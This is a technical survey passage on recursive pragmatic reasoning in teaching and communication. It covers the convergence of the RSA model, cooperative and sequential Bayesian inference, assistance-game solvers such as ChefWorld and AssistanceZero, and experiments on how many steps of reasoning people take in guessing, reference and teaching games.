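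Zeros in M change what happens below the threshold. In the path example, let y be 1 divided by the robot's belief that pavement means "allowed". One round of RSA reasoning replaces y with y^α + 2, and R0 starts at y = 3. At α = 1/2, y rises towards 4, so the robot's confidence that pavement means "forbidden" rises from 2/3 towards 3/4. The choice of path stays informative because nobody walks on grass she knows is forbidden. In simulations with a table of zeros and ones, Zaslavsky and colleagues also found that for α below 1, the recursion converged to a solution that was still informative but worse than the ones for α of 1 or more.

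The threshold also moves when there are more data than hypotheses. With the gravel path added, the update becomes y^α/2 + 2, starting from 2.5. The robot's confidence levels off at 0.75 for α = 1, as before, at 0.79 for α = 1.1, and at 0.89 for α = 1.2. It approaches 1 only when α is above about 1.21, and the agents then reach the perfect code that cooperative inference moves away from. No value of λ could do this, because M contains only zeros and ones here. Raising α can, because the table contains fractions after one round of reasoning.

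### What the RSA recursion maximizes

Since a softmax teacher favors useful words, it is natural to assume that the recursion makes communication steadily more successful. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that it maximizes something else:

G = [entropy of the teacher's choices for a given hypothesis] + α × [average utility]

The teacher and learner take turns updating, and each update maximizes G while the other agent is held fixed. G therefore never falls, and because it has an upper bound, it must converge. The entropy term can be interpreted as ease, since a teacher who picks words at random makes no effort to select them.

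This objective also explains the threshold. Suppose there are no word costs, the priors are uniform, and both agents use the same doubly stochastic table. The average log of the learner's belief in the truth is then exactly minus the entropy, H, so

G = H − αH = (1 − α) × H

When α is below 1, G is highest for the table with the most entropy, which is random choice. When α is above 1, it is highest for a table with no entropy, which is a one-to-one code. At α = 1, every doubly stochastic table has the same objective value, 0, so the starting table determines which one results.

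Zaslavsky and colleagues proved the corresponding result for all pairs of rules, given uniform priors, equal costs, as many words as meanings and no zeros. If words have different costs, the value of α at which uninformative speech stops being optimal either stays at 1 or rises. Their result identifies the highest value of G, but the recursion may not reach it because G can have several local peaks.

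Since the entropy term doesn't involve the learner, the learner's update can only raise utility. The teacher's update can lower it if her entropy rises enough to compensate. This happens in every round in the α = 1/2 column of the table above. G rises from 0.318 towards 0.347, while the probability of successful communication falls from 0.556 towards 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite in simulations, where more rounds always gave higher accuracy, with most of the gain in the first few. They generated 200 random tables of zeros and ones for each of several sizes and ran up to 50 rounds at α = 1. Zaslavsky's group suspects that simulations did not show the decline because they usually start with a teacher whose choices are already almost as random as the table allows, so entropy can increase only slightly.

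Even at α = 1, more reasoning can do harm. Take the gravel example again, but suppose that people who may use the grass nearly always do, so that pavement and gravel each have an entry of 0.01 under "allowed". The literal pair already communicates almost perfectly. Here y starts at 52, and each round replaces it with y/2 + 2. The transmission index equals 1 − 1/y, so it goes as follows:

| Level | Transmission index |
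|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.900 |
| limit | 0.750 |

The teacher slowly loses a good habit because her rule rewards spreading her choices over two equivalent surfaces. Zaslavsky and colleagues describe a similar bias in RSA. When they added a word that fits every meaning, such as "friend", the optimal speaker at α = 3 used it to vary how she described one of the people, which added entropy without reducing the listener's accuracy. Their rate-distortion version does not have this bias.

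The table can also adapt to the agents' reasoning. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games* (Carlsson and Dubhashi, 2023) studied agents that name colors, using a variant of RSA that accounts for how similar the colors are. When the meanings were derived from human languages, one or two levels of reasoning brought the agents very close to the theoretical limit on efficiency. When artificial agents learned their own meanings, deeper reasoning during learning led to more ambiguous ones, presumably because a clear literal meaning is less necessary when the listener can work out what the speaker intended.

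### Greed in place of depth

With a high α, one round of reasoning can achieve what would otherwise take many. In the path example, R0 assigns "allowed" a probability of 1/3 when it sees the human on pavement and 1 when it sees her on grass. At α = 4, if grass is allowed, H1 gives pavement a weight of 1/81 and grass a weight of 1, so she walks on the grass with probability 81/82. Pavement then has probability 1 under "forbidden" and 1/82 under "allowed", so R1 takes it to mean "forbidden" with probability 82/83.

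At α = 1, Rk reaches 1 − 1/(2k + 3), which equals 82/83 at k = 40. In general, one round at power α matches (3^α − 1)/2 rounds at α = 1:

| α, with one round of reasoning | Robot takes pavement to mean "forbidden" | Same confidence at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | R1 |
| 2 | 10/11 | R4 |
| 3 | 28/29 | R13 |
| 4 | 82/83 | R40 |

The human's choices also match, since H40 at α = 1 walks on the grass with the same probability, 81/82. However many walks and interpretations an observer saw in this task, they could not tell a greedy pair that reasons once from a pair with α = 1 that reasons forty times.

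Fits to experimental data have the same problem. Wang and colleagues fitted two models to people's bets about how many of three apples were red after hearing statements like "some of the apples are red". One model used a single round with a power of 3.4, and the other used full convergence, where the power made no difference. Both captured the inference from "some" to "not all". The two models also used different base rates of red apples, 0.62 and 0.82, so the difference in priors could offset part of the difference in depth.

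Zaslavsky and colleagues object to the common view that α trades off against depth. In their account, α sets how much the agents value success relative to ease, and further rounds only bring them closer to the best compromise between the two. The path example supports them when α is low. At α = 1/2, the robot's confidence never exceeds 3/4 at any depth, whereas R1 reaches 4/5 at α = 1, so raising α can replace extra depth here, but not the reverse.

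Some tasks do separate the two. In an example that Zaslavsky and colleagues use, there are three faces and three words:

| | Mustache only | Glasses and mustache | Hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mustache" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Glasses" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

RSA usually starts with a literal listener, who divides its belief equally among the faces that fit. For the middle face, "mustache" and "glasses" each leave this listener with a belief of 1/2, so the speaker is indifferent between them, however greedy she is. After one round, the listener believes that "mustache" means the first face with probability 2/3, whatever the value of α. The listener also takes "glasses" as a sign of the middle face, since "hat" would have identified the third one. In the second round, the speaker can therefore favor "glasses" for the middle face, and at α = 4 the listener's belief that "mustache"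 means the first face rises to 0.98. An experimenter who wants to measure depth should look for ties like this one, because making the speaker greedier doesn't break them.

### When both sides take the best option

For exact best response, more reasoning never reduces the shared payoff, which is the probability that the learner picks the right hypothesis. With the learner's rule fixed, the teacher moves all her probability for each hypothesis to the data most likely to succeed, and no other teaching rule can do better. With the teacher's rule fixed, the learner then moves all its probability for each datum to the most likely hypothesis, and no other learning rule can do better. Neither step includes a reward for entropy, so each maximizes the payoff alone and cannot lower it.

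The recursion must also stop. With ties split evenly, each agent has only finitely many rules available, so the sequence eventually repeats one. The payoff can't rise around this cycle and still return to its starting value, so it must stay constant. When the payoff doesn't rise, every datum that was optimal before a step is still optimal after it. Each set of optimal data therefore contains the previous one, and because the cycle ends where it began, all the sets must be equal. The repeated rule is then a fixed point. Franke proved that best response always reaches a fixed point in his interpretation games and that these fixed points are equilibria, so neither agent could gain by changing its rule alone. Linglib's *IBR Convergence* contains a version of this proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

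Less has been proved for RSA. At α = 1 with equal costs, the Sinkhorn results show that the teaching and learning rules themselves converge. For other values, the argument from G shows only that the score converges, so the rules might still drift among tables with equal scores. As of April 2026, Linglib's *RSA Convergence Theory (Stub)* listed convergence to a fixed point as a result still to be restated, with the old proofs removed. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) proves that "honest-signaling" games have only one equilibrium of a certain correlated type, in which each state has its own signal. The games here have a separate equilibrium for every one-to-one code, so uniqueness can't be used to prove that they converge.

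Even when the payoff never falls, it can stop rising before it reaches the maximum. This happens with the literal learner from the transport section, for whom d1 is the best datum for both h1 and h2. A best-response teacher shows d1 for both of them and d3 for h3. Because she never shows d2, the learner keeps its literal reading of d2, which gives h1 a probability of only 0.4. She gets 0.5 by showing d1, so she has no reason to switch, and nothing changes in later rounds. The pair succeeds two-thirds of the time, although a perfect code was available.

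A softmax teacher avoids this problem because she occasionally makes second-best choices, from which the learner can infer what the spare datum could mean. At α = 2, she shows d2 for h1 39% of the time, more often than for either of the other hypotheses. The learner therefore comes to associate d2 with h1, which makes d2 a better choice for h1 in the next round. The index passes 0.9 in the third round and approaches 1.

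But softmax agents can also fail to reach a one-to-one code, even when α is above 1 and their choices sharpen. Suppose the literal learner's beliefs in h1, h2 and h3 are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on seeing d1, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90 on seeing d2, and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 on seeing d3. At α = 2, d1 ends up meaning both h1 and h2, while d2 and d3 both mean h3, so the index is again 2/3. Using d2 for h1 would raise the index, but small shifts in that direction shrink in every round.

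Yuan and colleagues tested rules between these two by letting each agent keep only its k most likely options in every round and set the rest to zero. Smaller values of k generally gave higher accuracy, but k = 2 did better than k = 1. With k = 1, each agent quickly settled on a one-to-one code, and the researchers suggest that the two agents often settled on different codes. In the researchers' model, an option that an agent drops can never return, but in Franke's model agents reconsider every option in each round, so a pairing excluded early can return later.

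All three recursions use M only as a starting point, so their results depend on where they start and when they stop. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, consider this a weakness and add that the convergence of RSA and best response "remains poorly understood". That is too pessimistic for best response, given Franke's proof. Their alternative gives each agent an explicit objective, the payoff minus a penalty for departing from the default meanings of words. The penalty applies in every round, so the default meanings continue to influence both agents. A heavier penalty keeps their average behavior closer to ordinary usage, and a lighter one lets them move further towards whatever code works best. The algorithm resembles RSA, except that each agent responds to an average of the other's past rules instead of only the latest one.

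## What changes when teaching takes many steps?

So far, the teacher has shown one datum and the learner has drawn one conclusion. Teaching often takes several examples, and the two agents can repeat the recursion before each one. But a person who works alongside a robot also has to get the job done while she teaches it. The best action then depends on what both agents will do later, so they have to plan.

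### One datum at a time

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* extends the fixed point to a series of examples. Each round has three steps:

1. Both agents rescale M until every row sums to 1 and the column for each hypothesis sums to n times the learner's current belief in it, where n is the number of data.
2. The teacher divides the column for the true hypothesis by its sum and draws a datum at random with the resulting probabilities.
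3. The learner looks up the row for that datum in the rescaled table. This row is the learner's new belief, and the next round starts from it.

The teacher can do the same calculation, so she always knows what the learner believes. For example, take the table with rows 4, 1 and 1, 1, and suppose the learner starts with equal priors. The first rescaling puts 2/3 on the main diagonal, so seeing d1 raises the learner's belief in h1 to 2/3. In the second round, the columns must sum to 4/3 and 2/3, which gives this table:

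| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.813 | 0.187 |
| d2 | 0.520 | 0.480 |

After a first d1, a second d1 raises the learner's belief in h1 to 0.813, while d2 lowers it to 0.520. If d2 came first and d1 second, the belief would end at 0.480. The order of the data therefore matters, which it never does when a learner just multiplies fixed likelihoods. The teacher also adapts to the learner's current belief. If h1 is true, she shows d1 with probability 0.61 when the learner's belief in h1 is 2/3, and with probability 0.72 when it is 1/3.

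By the paper's consistency theorem, the learner's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 in probability, which means that for any threshold below 1, the chance that the belief exceeds it approaches 1 as the rounds continue. The theorem requires a table without zeros, at least as many data as hypotheses, and a positive prior for the truth. No column may be a multiple of another, which excludes the two prohibitions in the earlier path example. Under these conditions, a series of examples can convey the true hypothesis even when the CI is low. The table above has a CI of only 0.556, but enough data will almost certainly convey either hypothesis.

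The proof first shows that the expected belief in the truth never falls. While the belief stays between two fixed bounds, such as 0.1 and 0.9, its expected value rises by at least some fixed amount every two rounds. This can't continue forever, because a belief cannot exceed 1, so the belief must approach either 0 or 1. To rule out 0, the proof uses the ratio of the belief in a false hypothesis to the belief in the true one. The expected value of this ratio stays the same in every round, but it would grow without limit if the belief in the truth had a positive chance of approaching 0.

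### How much faster is it?

Ordinary Bayesian inference, in which the teacher draws every datum independently from the same column of M and the learner uses the same likelihoods throughout, is also consistent. With either method, the log odds in favor of the truth eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The rate is the relative entropy D(p‖q), defined earlier, where p is a column of probabilities for the true hypothesis and q is one for its closest competitor. For ordinary inference, p and q are the columns of M divided by their sums. For the sequential method, p is uniform, and we get q by dividing each entry of the competing column by the true column's entry in the same row, then dividing the results by their sum.

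The uniform p comes from the fixed data frequencies discussed in the transport section. When the learner is nearly certain of h, the column for h must sum to almost n. Since no row can sum to more than 1, every entry in that column approaches 1, so the teacher chooses data at random.

In the example above, the rates for h1 are 0.193 for ordinary inference and 0.223 for the sequential method. For h2, both are 0.223. The researchers compared the rates on random tables of many shapes, averaging over the hypotheses in each table. The sequential method was faster on average for every shape, and in more than half of the individual tables. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster in all of the 100 million tables they sampled for each size. In the short run, on tables with 20 data and 20 hypotheses, its learner also had a higher expected belief in the truth after 5 rounds and after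 30, with less variation between runs.

These comparisons leave out a simpler kind of cooperation, in which the agents rescale M once and use the resulting table for every datum. In the two-by-two example, this gives a rate of 0.231 for both hypotheses, slightly better than rescaling in every round. After two data, the expected belief in the truth is 0.591 for ordinary inference, 0.598 for the sequential method and 0.600 for the table rescaled once. The simulations are good evidence that cooperation speeds up learning, but they don't show that rescaling in every round is better than rescaling once.

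### When the teacher misjudges the learner

The teacher chooses each datum for the learner she has in mind, whose beliefs may differ from the real learner's. Once she thinks the learner is nearly certain, she starts choosing data at random. A learner who keeps receiving uniformly random data will provably become certain of some hypothesis, and the probability of ending up with any given one equals the learner's current belief in it. So any doubt the real learner still has about the truth when the teacher starts choosing at random becomes a chance of permanent error. An ordinary Bayesian learner would recover from a poor prior, because the data would continue to favor the truth.

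To see how much this matters, the researchers gave the teacher a wrong estimate of the learner's prior, using five random three-by-three tables and three random four-by-four tables. They ran 10,000 teaching sequences for each setting. The probability of eventual success fell roughly in a straight line as the error grew. They conjecture that if the two priors are less than ε apart, the probability of success is greater than

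1 − ε / (the teacher's estimate of the learner's prior for the true hypothesis)

If that estimate is 1/3, for example, an error of up to 0.05 would reduce the success rate by at most 0.15. They offer no proof, and the simulations cover only very small tables. When they changed the learner's table instead, the success rate fell slowly for changes in one direction and rapidly for changes perpendicular to it.

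They also applied the method to a grid three squares high and five wide. The possible goals, A and B, are in the top corners, and the teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row. She can move left, up or right. Each entry of M is the value of the square she would reach, which is multiplied by γ for every step left to the goal. If the goal is A, left and up are equally efficient, but only left distinguishes A from B. With γ at 0.5, an ordinary teacher goes left or up with probability 0.44 each, while the cooperative teacher goes left with probability 0.53 and up with probability 0.33. After a step left and a step up, the cooperative learner believes in A with probability 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary learner. With γ at 0.9, the two beliefs are almost identical. Both methods were robust to a difference of 0.1 between the teacher's and the learner's γ, though ordinary inference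 was somewhat more stable.

### Planning with a partner

In the grid with γ at 0.5, the cooperative teacher steps right, away from her goal, 13% of the time. This carries no penalty, because the model measures only what the learner believes. In an assistance game, a wasted step lowers both players' reward, so the human has to weigh how much an action tells the robot against how much it advances the task.

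The time needed to plan for two cooperating agents with different private information can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because the human's reward parameter θ is the only private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. She takes the action listed for her own θ. The robot knows the rule, so it can use her action to update its belief about θ. Every pair of strategies in the game has a matching coordinator strategy that earns the same reward, so the coordinator's best strategy gives the human and robot their best pair of strategies.

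The game thus becomes a standard single-agent planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The best strategies depend only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. This solution assumes that the players agree on their strategies in advance, including which pair to use if several are equally good.

The reduced problem is still large. A human with four actions and five possible goals has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible rules, and the coordinator has to consider each of them together with each robot action.

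In their own experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated a single best response. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. A literal human went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. A human who anticipated the robot's inference also visited the other rewarding areas, and the robot learned considerably more from her across 500 random reward functions. The robot lost the least reward when it expected her to be moderately rational. It learned nothing if it expected her to act randomly, and if it expected her to act perfectly, too many reward functions would have led her along the same path.

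### A fixed point inside each step

Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution that doesn't require a perfectly rational human or an agreement before the game. Their model has four equations, which use Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) for the team's expected total reward when the world is in state s, the robot's belief about θ is b, the human takes action a_H, and the robot takes action a_R.

The human sees the robot's action, then chooses hers with probability

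π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The rationality β works like α in the RSA model, but it multiplies the expected reward instead of the log of the learner's belief. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) is proportional to π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

The robot itself takes the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over its belief about θ and over what the human would do in response. The last equation, a Bellman equation, defines Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

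Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × [expected Q at the next step, starting from s′ and b′]

In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating beliefs is known before planning starts, but here it depends on the solution. Calculating Q requires the robot's next belief, b′, which depends on the human's choice probabilities, which in turn depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point of this loop at every step, working backwards from the last turn, when the human has no reason to teach and just does whatever helps the task most. They note that the fixed point may not be unique, a problem discussed in a later section.

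The model was tested in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The human and the robot can both chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup and the robot starts out expecting salad. On her second turn, the human waits. Given the same actions, a literal robot fails to infer the right recipe, but a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it helps her make soup.

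With four recipes and a robot that initially considers them equally likely, the pairs cooked the right meal with these probabilities:

| Human's rationality | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Deeper reasoning helps little at β = 1, because the human's choices are too noisy to carry much information. At β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the standard pair. However, the comparison changes both players, so it doesn't separate the benefit of a human who teaches from that of a robot that expects teaching. The simulated human also always matched the robot's model of her. A later section covers cases where she doesn't.

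### A faster way to plan

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the human's rules. Their method considers complete plans for the robot, such as "prepare meat now, then bread if she prepares bread, and tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes". Once a plan is fixed, we know what will follow each human action. The human knows θ, so we can calculate the value of each action to her and find the best one directly. The number of options to examine at each step falls from

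(human actions)^(number of goals) × (robot actions)

to just the number of robot actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut never discards the best solution.

It also removes the loop in the equations of Fisac and colleagues, because the human's response depends on the robot's plan, not on its belief. The robot needs its belief only at the end, to choose the plan with the highest expected value. The human can be imperfect in any way that depends only on the values of her actions, but the method still assumes that she knows how the robot will respond to each action.

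In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one finished in under half a second. Malik and colleagues also built the shortcut into approximate planners and used it on a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

In one solution, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which don't go in the sandwich. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but preparing bread might confuse the robot, because both recipes use it. The robot knows that she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

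Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two simulated robots, one that expected teaching and one that was literal. Across all tasks, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with five recipes the robot that expected teaching did significantly better. Ten participants preferred it, though the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" and which was an "observer", which may have influenced their ratings. Even so, many participants reported behaving similarly with both.

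### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) proved in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that assistance games need only one round of reasoning when they meet two conditions. First, the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal must not be among her best actions for any other goal. Second, the team must get as much reward with these actions as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. One round then takes the agents from H0 and R0 to H1 and R1 (the paper calls these four agents H0, R1, H2 and R3). No other pair of strategies can do better than H1 and R1, because none can beat a fully informed team. The paper's algorithm checks both conditions and finds the solution in time proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions.

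In their example, a human and a robot each have one block left to place on a structure. The first possible shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human could start at the side for either shape but on top only for the second, as pavement fits both rules in the path table and grass fits only "allowed". If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, seeing her place a block at the side raises that probability only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If she starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which also gives the second shape, so she has no way to get the first. The pedagogic human starts at the side only for the first shape and on top only for the second, and a robot that expects this always builds what she wants.

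This solution requires her to notice very small advantages. If the literal robot always took its best action, she would gain nothing by placing her block at the side to get the first shape, because she would fail either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore assume that she expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes. If the robot's rationality is 10 and its initial belief is 0.2, the right signal is worth only about 0.0025 more to her than the wrong one, on a scale where a finished shape is worth 2. A real person probably would not act on such a small difference, though a perfectly rational human would.

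*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who have to learn their strategies by playing the same game repeatedly. In each round the human has a preference that the assistant can't see, and afterwards both observe the reward. The human's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, so that the assistant has time to adapt. In the long run, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

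The players need about 16 times as many rounds to halve their average shortfall from this guarantee. If they agree in advance just on how sequences of human actions correspond to assistant strategies, they need only about four times as many. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a specially designed algorithm, and there is no reason to think people learn this way.

Much larger games become manageable if we fix a model of the human and look only for the assistant's best response to it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AssistanceZero*, training an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the goal and the human's next actions, and the assistant chooses its actions by using these predictions to search over possible futures.

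The result depends on the model of the human, so they compared eight models. Those that only maximized reward built houses much faster than people do, and those that only imitated recorded players built them too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real players. Half of the recordings it learned from showed people playing with a human assistant, so it could learn any teaching they did without explicit recursive reasoning.

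With this model as its partner, the assistant built 26% of each house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. Real players gave the *AssistanceZero* assistant an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections: after a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

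## How deeply do people reason about each other?

How well an assistant works depends on how well it models the human, and any such model needs an assumption about how many steps of reasoning people carry out. Cooperative inference describes the fixed point that the reasoning would approach if it continued forever. In most experiments by economists who study games, people take one or two steps.

### Levels instead of a fixed point

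A level-k model begins with a level-0 player, who follows a rule called the anchor and doesn't reason about anyone else. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Game theorists count every response as a step, so on the path the literal human H0 is at level 0, the literal robot R0 at level 1, the pedagogic human H1 at level 2 and the pragmatic robot R1 at level 3.

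The usual test is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 33.3, and a level-2 player guesses 22.2. The only fixed point is everyone guessing 0.

A level-2 player in this model believes that everybody else is at level 1, which is a strange thing to believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels instead. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

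f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes k steps knows the relative shares of everyone below but assumes that nobody else thinks as far. With τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to guess 33.3. Their average would be 40, so the player guesses 26.7.

| Steps | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
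|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| No limit | almost none | 0 | 22.3 |

The last row shows how the two models differ. In the level-k model, deeper reasoning leads to the fixed point, even if nobody else has reached it. In the cognitive hierarchy, it leads to the best response to the actual population, whose average is about 33.5. A robot could likewise respond to the actual mix of people on the path. If half of them are literal and half are pedagogic, it should take pavement to mean "forbidden" with probability 0.73. As long as half of them stay literal, that probability should never exceed 0.8, however deeply the other half reason.

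Stopping early also makes the anchor matter more. The literal human's habits had no effect on the robot's final beliefs at the fixed point on the path, but they have a large effect on R0. In the guessing game, a player who starts from 100 instead of 50 would guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6 in the first three steps. A guess of 30 could then be about one step from 50 or three steps from 100, so we can't infer someone's depth from their choice without knowing where they started.

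### Guessing games

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13 per round. Different groups aimed for one-half, two-thirds or four-thirds of the average. In the first round, the average guess in the two-thirds groups was 36.7. Nobody in the one-half or two-thirds groups chose 0. Almost half of the guesses in those groups were close to one or two steps down from 50, and only 6% to 10% were at three steps or more.

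The four-thirds groups helped to identify the anchor. Best responses that start from 50 rise to 67 and then 89, while those that start from 100 stay at 100. The median guess was 66, and the guesses clustered around the steps from 50. Nagel reports that in 1994 Stahl and Wilson found similar depths of reasoning in other one-shot games, where people reasoned one or two steps or played the equilibrium.

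Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a median of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 also accounted for results from nearly 100 games of several kinds, so they suggest 1.5 as a default. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) surveyed experiments in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* and concluded that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

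These numbers don't show a limit on how deeply people can reason. Two-thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so the players who stopped at two steps made nearly the best possible guess. A player who could reason all the way to 0 would still have been wrong to choose it. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes advanced game theorists as coming close to 0, which could reflect what they expect of one another as much as how well they reason.

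The two-player version avoids this problem. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can never lose, whatever the other player chooses. Anyone who reasons even one step should therefore choose 0, which would be 78% of players with τ at 1.5. Camerer and colleagues report that people choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but far less often than the model predicts. Some people evidently miss this step even though it doesn't require predicting the other player's choice.

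People can also reach a fixed point without reasoning all the way to it. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In one two-thirds group, the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2, 10.0 and 3.2. But when she measured each guess from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two steps. The players were repeating the same short reasoning from a lower starting point. A teacher and a learner who work together long enough might approach a shared code in the same way, without either thinking more than a step or two ahead.

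Another reason for caution in applying these results to teaching is that a player wins the guessing game by being one step ahead of everyone else, whereas a teacher wants the learner to keep up with her. She may also know her learner far better than she would know a room of strangers. The economists' experiments make shallow reasoning a sensible starting assumption, but we need studies of communication to learn how deeply people reason about each other when they communicate.

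### Faces and apples

In a reference game, a speaker chooses a word so that a listener can pick out one of several objects, such as the three faces described earlier. To understand that "glasses" means the middle face, the listener only has to notice that the speaker would have said "hat" for the third. Understanding that "mustache" means the first face is harder, because it relies on the speaker knowing that the listener can make the easier inference.

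In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) gave people inferences like these, of varying difficulty. They compared a model that treats everyone alike with one in which individuals reason to different depths. The second model predicted the answers better, especially for listeners. Averages can hide such differences. If half of all listeners guess between two faces and the other half always choose correctly, the group is right 75% of the time. The average would be the same if every listener had a 75% chance of choosing correctly, but a robot that assumed this would misjudge every listener in the mixed group.

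Wang and colleagues compared depths of reasoning using averages of this kind from Goodman and Stuhlmüller's experiment with bets on red apples, described earlier. One round of reasoning and the fixed point both captured the inference from "some" to "not all".

A small calculation shows why that inference reveals so little about depth. Suppose the speaker can say that none, some or all of the three apples are red, and the listener starts out considering every number equally likely. "Some" is literally true of one, two or three red apples, so a literal listener assigns a probability of 1/3 to all three being red. After one round, the listener reasons that the speaker would probably have said "all" if all three were red, and the probability falls to 1/9. Another round lowers it to 1/21, and at the fixed point it is 0. Every listener who reasons at all moves in the same direction, and depth changes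 only how much doubt remains. Greediness changes that too. With the power of 3.4 that Wang and colleagues used for their one-round model, a single round lowers the probability to about 0.01.

The two models also assumed different base rates of red apples. If the listener's last step is Bayes' rule, the base rate alone determines the odds that two apples are red rather than one after the listener hears "some". Those odds are 1.6 to 1 in the one-round model and 4.6 to 1 at the fixed point. This difference comes from the prior rather than from depth. An experimenter could help separate the effects of prior and depth by asking people what they expected before anyone spoke, and by looking at each person's bets instead of the average.

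Their comparison of number words favors sharper choices, which can come from either extra depth or a higher power. The fixed point matched people's interpretations better than one round did, but they set the power to 1 for both models. If "two" literally means two or more, one round at that power leads the listener to believe with probability 0.66 that it means exactly two. One round with a power of 3.4 would raise that probability to 0.90.

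### Teaching games

The rectangle game was one of three that Shafto and colleagues used to test the fixed point. In the second game, 28 people looked at 27 lines of varying length and picked three to show somebody else what the whole set was like. Random choice would mostly produce three medium lines. Nearly half of the participants chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the fixed point predicts. Another 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the set. Those who thought a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range than those who thought the lines were picked at random.

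In the third game, participants learned how three variables affected each other, then chose two to switch on so that a learner could work out the causal connections. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher for all three causal structures.

These are strong results, but the rival model in each case was random choice. One round of reasoning also beats random choice, and it often predicts the same thing as the fixed point. Shafto and colleagues work through a miniature rectangle game in which the learner has to identify a segment of a line. It is equivalent to a line with three positions and six possible segments, where the teacher marks two positions as inside or outside. We can calculate how often she would choose certain pairs:

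| Segment | Pair she marks | At random | One round | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three positions | First and third, both inside | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First two positions | First inside, third outside | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| First position only | First inside, third outside | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |

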